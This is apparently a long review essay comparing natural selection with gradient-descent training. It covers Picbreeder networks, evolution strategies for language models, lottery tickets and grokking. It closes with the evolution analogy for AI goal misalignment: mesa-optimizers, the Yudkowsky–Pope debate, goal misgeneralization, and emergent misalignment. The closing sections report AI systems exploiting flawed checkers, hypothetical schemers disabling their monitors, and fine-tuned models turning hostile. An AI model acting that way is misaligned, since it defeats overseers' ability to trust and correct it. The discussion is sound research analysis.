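Selection did favor networks with interesting offspring, and this could explain why single weights have such tidy effects. But that preference depended on what the users wanted. A program that selects networks for how closely they match a skull gives no advantage to those that could easily be changed to produce a different skull.

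Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) that helps to separate these factors. It used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people guiding the search. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original networks, which may be a sign of the same kind of disorder.

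| | Fixed target picture | No fixed target, people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Bloated networks, probably disorderly | Orderly networks |
| Gradient descent | Disorderly networks | No established method |

With a fixed target, both methods seem to produce disorder. Evolution produces order when people choose freely, so selection alone can't explain the order. Kumar and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and suggest that the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm. We can't tell from the table whether the lack of a target or the people's taste made the difference, because both changed together. The table's empty cell is gradient descent under similar conditions, and we won't know what that produces until someone runs the experiment.

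### Does the order matter, and can training produce it?

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the orderly networks also learn differently. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. They trained each network on only part of its picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards an altered version and then back towards the original. After 30 of these cycles, they checked how much the rest of the picture had deteriorated.

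The evolved networks' advantage applies only to some kinds of change. They forgot less on all four alterations that suited their organisation, such as opening the mouth, but every network forgot a great deal when the alteration was an X painted on one side of the skull.

Those four alterations came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which might have favoured them. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw two new targets, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network changed more at first, mainly because its outlines shifted, but then it stabilised while the gradient-trained one kept deteriorating. The gradient-trained network became the worse of the two within 14 to 26 cycles on a measure of what the picture depicts, and within 26 to 67 cycles on a pixel-by-pixel measure.

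They also found that gradient descent can produce some of the same resistance to forgetting. For the butterfly, they added a term to the loss that penalised hidden neurons for responding differently to mirror-image points. This reduced later forgetting by 47% on average over 20 runs, compared with ordinary gradient training. Enforcing symmetry about the wrong axis made forgetting worse. In a second method, they trained the network to treat pixels as similar when the evolved network did, which reduced forgetting on three of the four tasks.

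So resistance to forgetting depends at least partly on how a network is organised, not on whether it evolved. The remedies still required people to specify the symmetry or supply an evolved network to imitate. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) try to make these remedies more general by learning an extra loss that rewards regular patterns of activity.

Some differences in internal activity are less informative than the skull's. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) found that networks trained by gradient descent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, had very different activity from the patterns that the paper's evolutionary search had found. The cosine distance was close to 1, which means almost no overlap. But two networks can have a distance of 1 only because they use different neurons for the same job. If one network responds to dogs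 with (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), the distance is 1, even though swapping the labels of one network's two neurons would make the responses identical.

### Settings with good neighbours

Evolution strategies allow a closer comparison, because they can start from the same network as gradient descent and optimize the same fixed target. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares them with the *finite-difference* method, which estimates a slope by making tiny changes to the parameters and measuring their effect. Evolution strategies make larger changes and optimize the average performance of the whole distribution of variants.

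Suppose a parameter setting scores 10, but moving the parameter by 1 in either direction reduces the score to 0. Another setting scores 8, and the same moves reduce it only to 7. The averages over the three positions are 3.3 and 7.3, so evolution strategies favor the second setting despite its lower score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 study found this effect in a network with nearly 167,000 parameters. Networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their parameters better than those trained with the finite-difference method.

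*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the two methods' updates become the same as the population grows. Its proof assumes that both methods make random changes of the same size, so it doesn't cover the 2018 case, where one method made tiny changes and the other made larger ones.

The robustness comes from averaging over neighbouring settings. Gradient descent doesn't typically do this, but it would also favour the setting whose neighbours also perform well if a developer added the same random noise to the parameters before every slope calculation.

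### Language models with a population of thirty

Until recently, researchers doubted that evolution strategies could train networks with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues applied them to seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each step used only 30 variants of the model, and when a variant scored below average, the update moved the model in the opposite direction to that variant's changes.

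The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 103 from 25, 4 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two common kinds of reinforcement learning that change the model along a calculated slope. Every method evaluated the same total number of training examples. These are the percentages of correct answers, with GRPO comparing 30 answers at a time:

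| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

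The smallest model shows one possible reason for the gap. It almost never solved a problem before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward. Evolution strategies change the model before it answers, and some of the changed versions may solve problems that the original never did.

A second experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a known correct one, so if the task was to name a primary colour, three random symbols would get the same reward as "Red". The model sometimes wrote such nonsense when trained with GRPO, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. It never did so when trained with evolution strategies, even without a penalty. Rewards also varied less between runs with evolution strategies, with standard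 deviations of 0.004 and 0.008 at two settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that parameter settings that make the model cheat usually lack neighbours that also score well, so averaging over neighbours steers the model away from them. This would extend the 2018 finding, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly, and each configuration had only four runs. The methods also explore differently, since evolution strategies add noise once, to the parameters, whereas reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word and so has more chances to produce a symbol that earns a reward.

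### Replications and criticisms

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*) ran Qiu and colleagues' code on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but did not reproduce evolution strategies' large advantage on Countdown. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, whereas the earlier gap on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was more than 22 points. Qiu and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning made little progress without careful tuning, so the size of the gap may depend on how well each team tuned reinforcement learning.

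The two groups also disagree about side effects. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward, but they measured this on questions from the training task. Abdi and colleagues report that evolution strategies cause catastrophic forgetting. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that evolution strategies can match GRPO's accuracy while moving the parameters much farther, and in almost perpendicular directions.

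The directions are less surprising given how many parameters the model has. If all the parameters mattered equally, a typical update based on 30 variants of a model with 7 billion parameters would be about 89.996 degrees from the true gradient. Nearly all of the movement is therefore random. This may not harm performance on the trained task if most directions don't affect the score, but it can still affect other abilities. The useless parameter *c* in the toy network could drift in the same way.

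It is unclear how much damage the extra movement causes. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), neither the distance that the parameters move nor the change in the model's output probabilities reliably predicts forgetting. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for language models because they drift far while making little progress. The method it proposes searches only among combinations of descent directions, which makes the variation far less random than in natural selection.

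Other studies measure the range of problems a model can solve. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models by whether at least one of several attempts is correct, which can reverse a ranking based on single attempts. A model that always solves half of the problems and never the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. One that solves every problem a quarter of the time scores 25% with one attempt, but about 90% with eight. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that evolution strategies give broader coverage than GRPO by this measure.

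Larger populations would reduce the random movement, but they take a lot of computation. EGGROLL, a method from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), reduces the computation per variant by building its noise from thin matrices of random numbers, much as low-rank adaptation builds its changes. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the smallest version needs only 8,192 random numbers. Each variant can then differ from the original only in a restricted way, but adding many variants together removes this restriction.

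Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that in a simplified model this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the random error at that width. They also tested an improved version of EGGROLL on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It beat the original in 11 of 14 settings and was never significantly worse, but both methods are evolution strategies, so the test doesn't compare evolution with gradient descent.

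None of these language models evolved from scratch. In every comparison with reinforcement learning, both methods started from a model that gradient descent had already pretrained, so most of the finished model's abilities come from pretraining, whichever method followed.

### From the product to the process

A cleaner experiment would give selection and gradient descent the same starting network, wiring and fixed target, and repeat each many times. Lasting differences between the two groups would show that the choice of process affects the resulting network. The dimerization study comes closest to this design and did find such differences. But changing the mutation rate or the step size can also affect the resulting network, so a difference between the groups doesn't show that only one process is adaptation.

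Identical products wouldn't settle the question either, as the three Othello networks showed. On Garson's theory, the answer depends on the training itself, so it would be the same whether or not the evolved skull network was more neatly organized internally.

These experiments matter more for definitions based on what a system can do. Buckley and colleagues, for example, require a system to get better at solving problems with experience. An orderly network that can learn a new facial expression without losing the rest of the face may come closer to meeting that requirement than a disorderly one. Lehman and Stanley's results suggest that gradient descent can also produce some of that order.

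## Competition among parts of a network during training

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, propose that a network develops during training as the immune system does, with its useful parts growing at the expense of the rest. Large networks have far more parameters than their tasks seem to need, and these parameters all start with random values. By chance, some combinations of connected parameters, which Erden and Faltings call weight patterns, are already slightly useful. On their account, these patterns are the variation, and gradient descent selects among them by strengthening those that reduce error and weakening the others.

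Erden and Faltings offer this as an interpretation and don't test it. In a fuller paper, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), they describe all of training as a single round of variation and selection, because nothing adds new random patterns later. The drought on Daphne Major was also a single round, and it made deep beaks more common without producing a new kind of beak. If training likewise only sorted the patterns that chance had supplied, a network could not end up better than the best of them. Either the random start already contains very good patterns, or training improves the patterns as well as choosing among them.

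### Winning tickets

The best-known evidence that the random start matters comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Record a network's random starting weights, then train it.
2. Remove ("prune") the smallest of the trained weights by fixing them at zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their recorded starting values.
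4. Train this smaller network, and repeat.

If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave about 11% of them. In networks that classified small images, Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights that learned about as well as the whole network, and sometimes faster. When they gave such a subnetwork new random starting values, it did worse. They called these lucky combinations of wiring and starting values "winning tickets".

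The experiments show that some parts of a randomly initialized network are better starting points for training than others. These parts, called winning tickets, still need to be trained. Because the researchers did the pruning, the experiments don't show that ordinary training selects these parts.

Frankle and other colleagues later found that in larger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values often failed, but resetting them to values from slightly later in training worked. In those networks, the winning ticket emerged only after some training. Other researchers pursued a stronger conjecture, that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without any training.

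This stronger conjecture describes a process much closer to selection. Suppose a task needs a weight of 0.7. Among 1,000 random weights between −1 and 1, one will probably lie within 0.002 of that value, so a program could keep it and delete the rest. Gradient descent would instead change a weight from, say, 0.1 to 0.7. Both methods end with a suitable weight, but only the first finds one that already existed.

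### Frequencies in clock arithmetic

Researchers can more easily see what existed beforehand when they know what the finished parts look like. In modular addition, totals start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If that number is 59, then 50 + 20 makes 11. Networks that learn this task often represent the numbers as points on circles. The numbers from 0 to 58 go round one circle once, another twice, and so on. The number of turns is the circle's frequency, and 29 different frequencies are possible.

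Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tracked the strength of every frequency during training. The random starting values contained a little of each, but only three to five frequencies survived, and the others faded almost to nothing. A frequency's starting strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. When the researchers made one frequency much stronger than the others before training, it survived nearly every time.

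These results support the selection reading better than the lottery tickets do, because there are distinct variants and their initial differences help to predict which ones last. But starting strength alone doesn't determine which variants last. In one test, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies a strong start and reduced the rest to almost zero, yet training sometimes revived one of the weakened frequencies. A rare variant can also spread under natural selection if it has an advantage, but they couldn't say what advantage the revived frequencies had.

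A frequency may be faintly present in a neuron before training, but training still has to make it useful. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Under the starting conditions that its proofs assume, the frequency that is strongest in a neuron at the start comes to dominate, because training increases its lead exponentially. Meanwhile, training also adjusts the frequency's *phases*, the angles at which its cycles begin. The phases on the neuron's input and output sides have no particular relation at first, and training brings them into the specific alignment that the learned solution requires.

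### How one part holds back another

Parts can differ in strength without competing. Garson counts parts as members of a population only if they affect one another's chances of lasting. The parts of a network do affect each other, because training adjusts them all in response to the same error.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two pathways, each of which multiplies an input of 1 by two equal weights. The weights are 0.2 in the strong pathway and 0.1 in the weak one, so the pathways contribute 0.04 and 0.01. If the correct output is 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies all four weights by the same factor. The strong pathway therefore always contributes four times as much as the weak one, and their contributions end up at 0.8 and 0.2. The weak pathway would have reached 1 on its own, so the strong pathway limited its growth. But training did not remove the weak pathway, and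 its contribution still grew to twenty times its original size.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for the kind of network that language models use. Such a network can predict the next word by *recall*, using an association it learned in training, such as "Turing" after "Alan". It can also predict by *copying*, in which it finds an earlier "Alan" in the same text and repeats the word that came next. Copying can therefore predict "Baker" when the text is about the mathematician Alan Baker. The circuit that copies is called an induction head.

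In their experiments, recall developed first. Once it is fully in place, and if the vocabulary is large, the average gradient for the copying circuit shrinks to this fraction of what it would otherwise be:

*f*ᵣ + (1 − *f*ᵣ)*f*ᵥ

Here *f*ᵣ is the share of words that are too rare to memorise, and *f*ᵥ is how often a common word is followed by something other than its usual partner. If these are 10% and 20%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If both are zero, recall already gets everything right, so training does not strengthen the copying circuit. The success of one circuit can therefore slow or prevent the growth of another by leaving fewer errors to correct.

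A part can also shrink because another succeeds. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied *grokking*, in which a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly succeeds on the new ones too. According to Varma and colleagues, the network first develops a circuit that memorises the examples, then more slowly develops a general one that works out the answers. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.

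Efficiency matters because these networks train with *weight decay*, an addition to the loss that penalises large weights. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weights' overall size, so if the memorising circuit needs a size of 10 and the general circuit needs 6, the memorising circuit's penalty is about 2.8 times as large. Training can then lower the loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. This resembles the kittens' visual cortex more than anything in plain gradient descent does, because one part loses strength as the other gains it.

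Varma and colleagues tested predictions from this explanation. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but a general method needs no extra weight for each new example, so memorising should be more efficient below some number of examples. The researchers took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and trained them further on only part of the data. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on new sums fell to nearly zero, however strong the weight decay was. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, as expected if the two circuits were about equally efficient. The explanation is incomplete, though, because grokking also happens without weight decay, only more slowly.

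The memorising circuit is also a good test of whether the winning circuits existed before training. To study memorisation alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers. Their version of the task has 113 possible answers, so the chance that an untrained network already gets 1,500 random answers right is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸⁰. Training must have built that circuit by joining thousands of pieces and giving each the right strength. Someone who favours selection could reply that the small pieces are the variants, and that training picks out the useful ones from those that happen to respond to particular examples, but joining and adjusting them would still be construction.

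The parts of a network can also work together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one of the surviving frequencies, the network could no longer add. With two it still made large errors, and with three it made almost none. Musat and colleagues found both rivalry and cooperation in a three-layer network that could build an induction head from any two of its layers. The starting weights determined which version formed, but the version that formed didn't always have large starting weights of its own. The version using layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a large weight that belonged to the version using layers 1 and 2. Those two versions share a part in layer 1, so it is hard to draw a clear boundary between them.

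### The same parts in a new role

The same part of a network can belong to the losing side at one point in training and the winning side later, whereas in natural selection the losing variants disappear. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues observed this in a two-layer network (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They gave the network two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character of the same type as one of them, and trained it to give the third character's label. Each type of character kept the same label throughout training.

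The network could copy the label shown with the matching character, or it could recall the right label from training and pick it out of the two on show. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that copies would then give the swapped label, while one that recalls would give the original. Early in training the network mostly copied, but it gradually switched to recall and eventually lost the ability to copy.

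Most of the parts that did the copying stayed when the network changed strategy. If this were selection among the network's parts, we might have expected them to fade and others to replace them. The relevant parts are *attention heads*, which bring in information from other positions in the sequence. The heads in the second layer, which fetch the label, did nearly the same job under both strategies. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into saved versions of the network from earlier in training, the versions that had originally copied still did so. The main change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous item came to attend to their own position.

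The two strategies therefore competed for the first layer, whose heads couldn't serve both at once. The same heads switched from one use to the other without outlasting any rivals, so on Garson's theory they gained no new function. The recall strategy has a better claim to one, since Garson allows a behaviour to gain a function by crowding out other behaviours.

The strategies also helped each other. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where only copying worked, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly once they gave it a second layer from a network that had ended up using recall. Copying never appeared if recall was already fully developed. Copying therefore depended on parts that training was also developing for recall, the strategy that replaced it. This is hard to describe as selection between two variants that were both present at the start.

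The outcome also depended on the data. In ordinary training the matching character was a different drawing of the same type. When the researchers used the identical drawing instead, copying became easier and no longer faded.

### Learning without new variation

Erden and Faltings explain catastrophic forgetting by treating training as a form of selection. The immune system keeps producing new variants, and mutations refine the ones that work. A trained network, by contrast, has already turned its random starting weights into organised patterns, and gradient descent can't create new variants in one part of the network while leaving the rest unchanged. The gradient from a new task acts on the whole network, so learning that task overwrites patterns used for the old one.

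A simpler explanation for part of this is that the current loss does not measure performance on the old task, as Erden and Faltings also point out. Suppose a network has one parameter, *x*, and its loss is (*x* − 3)² on an old task and (*x* − 5)² on a new one. After the network learns the old task, *x* is 3. Training on the new task alone then moves *x* to 5, and the loss on the old task rises from 0 to 4. If the network trained on both tasks together, *x* would settle at 4, with a loss of 1 on each.

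Larger networks usually have enough parameters to avoid such a compromise. Erden and Faltings note that a network can keep both skills if it learns them in parallel, or if it revisits old examples while learning the new task. Since the network has the capacity for both, it loses the old skill because nothing in the new training protects it. The same explanation fits the networks that lost the ability to add, because Varma and colleagues had only removed examples and had not introduced a new task.

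The lack of local variation better explains why a network doesn't set aside new parts for a new task. In the example, a second parameter used only for the new task could go to 5 while *x* stayed at 3, and both losses would be zero. Ordinary training has no step that adds such a parameter. Fresh variation alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Evolution strategies generate it at every step, yet Abdi and colleagues found that these strategies caused forgetting in language models. However, evolution strategies perturb all the parameters at once, whereas local variation would appear only where it was needed.

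Erden and Faltings have designed a learning system on this principle. It generates new structures alongside the old ones and retains those that prove useful. They say they can guarantee in theory that it keeps what it has learned. "Selection among the parts of a network" would describe this kind of training much better than it describes gradient descent.

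## The comparison with human evolution and experiments on learned goals

People like sweet foods because sweetness was once a reliable sign of energy, and ancestors who sought it out left more descendants. Today many people sweeten their coffee with sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Several writers on AI see a warning in cases like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants.
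2. The humans it produced want other things, and pursue them even when this leaves them with fewer descendants.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that explain this mismatch.
4. So a trained system may want something other than what its developers trained it to do.

The argument depends only on training and natural selection sharing whatever caused the mismatch in humans, so training doesn't have to be selection in the strict sense.

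### From an analogy to a prediction

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument a technical form. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good parameters. They call a trained network that also searches a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

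Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to the outer optimizer and human brains to the mesa-optimizers. People make plans, but they rarely plan to make their genes more common, and some decide not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case can support the conclusion that such mismatches may happen, but it can't show how often they do.

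They also give an example that doesn't involve evolution. Suppose a system learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the system might go to the door or to a red object. This is the same problem as the zebras on grass, but with a goal instead of a visual feature.

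A separate question is why training would produce a system that searches at all. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a simple model. Training has a budget of *P* units of optimisation, where one unit is enough to halve the number of remaining candidates. Building a network that can do *x* units of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*). Training spends the rest on ready-made responses, divided among *N* different situations. The network can apply all of its own searching to whichever situation it is in, so the total for each situation is

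(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, the best value of *x* is 5, which gives a total of 102.5, barely more than the 100 available without searching. With 50 situations, the best value is 25, which gives 32.5, compared with 20 without searching. Varied environments therefore favour systems that search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants have only simple responses, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in new circumstances. The model doesn't predict what objective such a system will have.

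Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, draws a stronger conclusion from human evolution. He and Nate Soares develop it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), using sucralose as one example. Someone who knew only that selection favoured ancestors who got enough energy would not have predicted that their descendants would make a sweetener that provides almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals of a powerful AI would be similarly hard to predict from its training, and would almost certainly not be the ones its developers intended.

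Going from "may" to "almost certainly" requires showing that training could easily lead to many different goals and that few of them are close to the intended one. An existence proof doesn't show this, and human evolution is evidence for it only if evolution closely resembles training.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope denies the resemblance. He works on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that their developers intend, and makes his case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He divides learning systems into three levels:

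| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activity in the network |

Evolution changes the genome, whereas gradient descent changes the model's parameters. Evolution can therefore alter how people learn, including the brain circuits that make some experiences rewarding, but it can't directly change what a person has learned to want.

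Yudkowsky had used ice cream as an example, because nothing in our ancestors' environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat. Pope explains the taste for it by ordinary learning. Someone eats ice cream, the reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Evolution could not have withheld the reward, because ice cream did not exist. AI developers can withhold rewards, and Pope advises them not to reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows.

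He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have favoured brains that attached value to that concept. A language model, by contrast, will presumably have some concept of human values while it is still in training, and training might be able to attach goals to that concept.

Pope's remaining objection is that the human case doesn't match the worry about AI, which is that one system will learn in one environment and then behave differently in another. People who like ice cream learned their tastes in modern surroundings, not on the savanna, so Pope counts ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. Two systems with different training usually differ more than one system does in two settings, so he thinks the comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is.

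The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of its developers' methods for controlling its goals, much as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. Pope attributes the human leap to brains learning much faster than genomes evolve. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. Death erased nearly all of that learning until culture began to preserve some of it. Pope says that to repeat this, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Ordinary training instead uses most of its computation to adjust a single large network.

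### Answers to Pope, and doubts about the human case

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and it doesn't apply to AI, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would exclude most arguments from analogy. That is a fair objection to ruling out evolution entirely, but anyone drawing the analogy still has to say what the two cases have in common, and Pope has eliminated some of the possible similarities.

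One point from the comparison still holds. If two goals have the same effects throughout natural selection or training, neither reproductive success nor reward can distinguish them. A taste for sweetness and a taste for energy had much the same effects while sweet foods contained energy, and the red door poses the same problem for a network. Evolution illustrates this point, but the point would hold even if humans had never evolved.

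Pope also accepts part of the conclusion. He thinks training a network on an objective almost never makes the network want to maximise that objective. He writes, "Predicting human text is something GPTs do, not something they want to do." Human brains constantly predict what their eyes are about to see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He and Yudkowsky agree that a system's goals can differ from its loss, but disagree about how far those goals are likely to be from what the developers wanted.

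*The Standard Analogy* presents this disagreement as a dialogue between two characters. One predicts that the goals of the first human-level AI will bear no resemblance to its training objective. The other, Simplicia, replies that experience contradicts this, because people routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. She is right about situations like those in training, but in those situations a good goal and a bad one can lead to the same behavior.

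Other critics question whether humans are a case of failure at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased reproductive success, the only measure that matters by evolution's standard. There are now more than 8 billion people. The essay adds that if clever species often stopped reproducing, we might expect to find ruined cities built by early relatives of elephants. But only one species has ever built cities, so the lack of ruins is weak evidence of how such species usually fare. The size of the population also doesn't show what people want. Selection could have produced 8 billion people who like sweetness and sex, as long as those tastes led to enough children. Many people do want children for their own sake, though, so the mismatch is less complete than the example of contraception suggests.

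It isn't clear that selection has a single objective for humans to miss. Each of an animal's two copies of a gene normally gets into half of its eggs or sperm. Male mice with a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype pass it to far more than half of their offspring, because it disables the sperm that lack it. It spreads even though it can make its carriers less fertile. A network's loss, by contrast, is a formula that the developers wrote down.

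The differences between selection and gradient descent therefore affect different parts of the argument:

| Difference | Premise affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training has an explicit loss, but selection has no stated objective | Selection favoured reproduction | A mismatch is easier to define for a network than for humans |
| Selection changes genomes, but gradient descent changes the parameters that store learning | Training resembles selection | Weakens it, because developers can act on learned preferences directly |
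| A genome has to describe a brain compactly, but gradient descent sets every parameter | Training resembles selection | Weakens it slightly, because compactness may favour systems that search |
| Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but language models have concepts of human values | Training resembles selection | Weakens it, if training can attach goals to those concepts |
| People go on learning in new surroundings, but developers often freeze a network before release | Training resembles selection | Makes the taste for ice cream a poor model of a frozen network |

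None of these differences affects the premise that humans want things other than reproduction, because that premise is only about humans.

### Running past the coin

An experiment on a single network avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. The researchers then put the coin in random places without training the network further. The character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

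Reaching the coin had meant reaching the end of the level, so the reward had not favoured one goal over the other. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the network became much more likely to head for the coin. This fits Pope's view that developers can correct a learned goal by changing the data, but they have to know which two goals the data did not separate.

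Another of their games resembles the human case more closely. The player collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it was useful to pick up every one. When there were more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it could not use. Its behaviour suggests that it had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although they had been valuable only as a means of opening chests, just as humans came to pursue sweetness for its own sake.

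These networks have goals by Butlin's criterion, because they learned what to do over many steps through reinforcement learning. Whether they are mesa-optimizers is less clear. A network that had only learned to move right and jump over things would also run past the coin, without searching through plans.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* (2025) applies the idea of selection to the motives inside one AI system. It concerns *cognitive patterns*, which are roughly pieces of internal processing that influence what the system does. According to a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the question to ask is which patterns lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to be selected. Such patterns are more likely to influence the system after its release. The post describes three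 kinds:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim at having influence after release, or at something close to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term aim, and try to keep their influence because it will help them achieve that aim later.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that paid off in training, such as writing code to fit particular tests or flattering the user.

In the idealised model, all three behave identically in training, doing whatever it favours most. If a checker has a flaw that gives full marks to a fake solution, all three will exploit it. After release, they behave differently. A schemer that got the chance might disable the system that monitors it. A kludge probably wouldn't, because its aims are tuned to the tasks it trained on and are unlikely to produce a competent plan for something so unfamiliar. So seeing an AI exploit a checker isn't enough to know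 how worried to be.

Applying this to gradient descent requires assuming that a pattern gains strength when its actions earn reward. That is roughly right, but the gradient also depends on how active each pattern was at the time. Suppose a network gives the fake solution a score of *au* + *bv*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two patterns, and *u* and *v* are how active each one is. If the fake solution earns a reward, the slopes for *a* and *b* are proportional to *u* and *v*. If both patterns are fully active (*u* = *v* = 1), they grow equally. If *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.2, the first pattern grows five times as fast as the second, although both favour the same action. If *v* is 0, the second doesn't grow at all.

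A motive that would do very well in training may therefore never develop, because nothing like it was active to begin with. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a method that improves a network by small steps will find a particular algorithm only if it is *reachable*, meaning that there is a path to it along which performance roughly keeps improving. To predict which motives a network will have, one needs to know what the network was like before as well as which motives would earn the most reward.

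Developers could test this if they were able to change which patterns are active while the model performs the rewarded behaviour. Training should then strengthen different motives, even though the reward and the behaviour stay the same.

### The same behaviour under different instructions

Several studies from 2025 did something like this by changing the instructions that a language model received during training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to humans. The original model gave no such answers. They also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class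 and the assistant wrote the same kind of code. This model did not become hostile.

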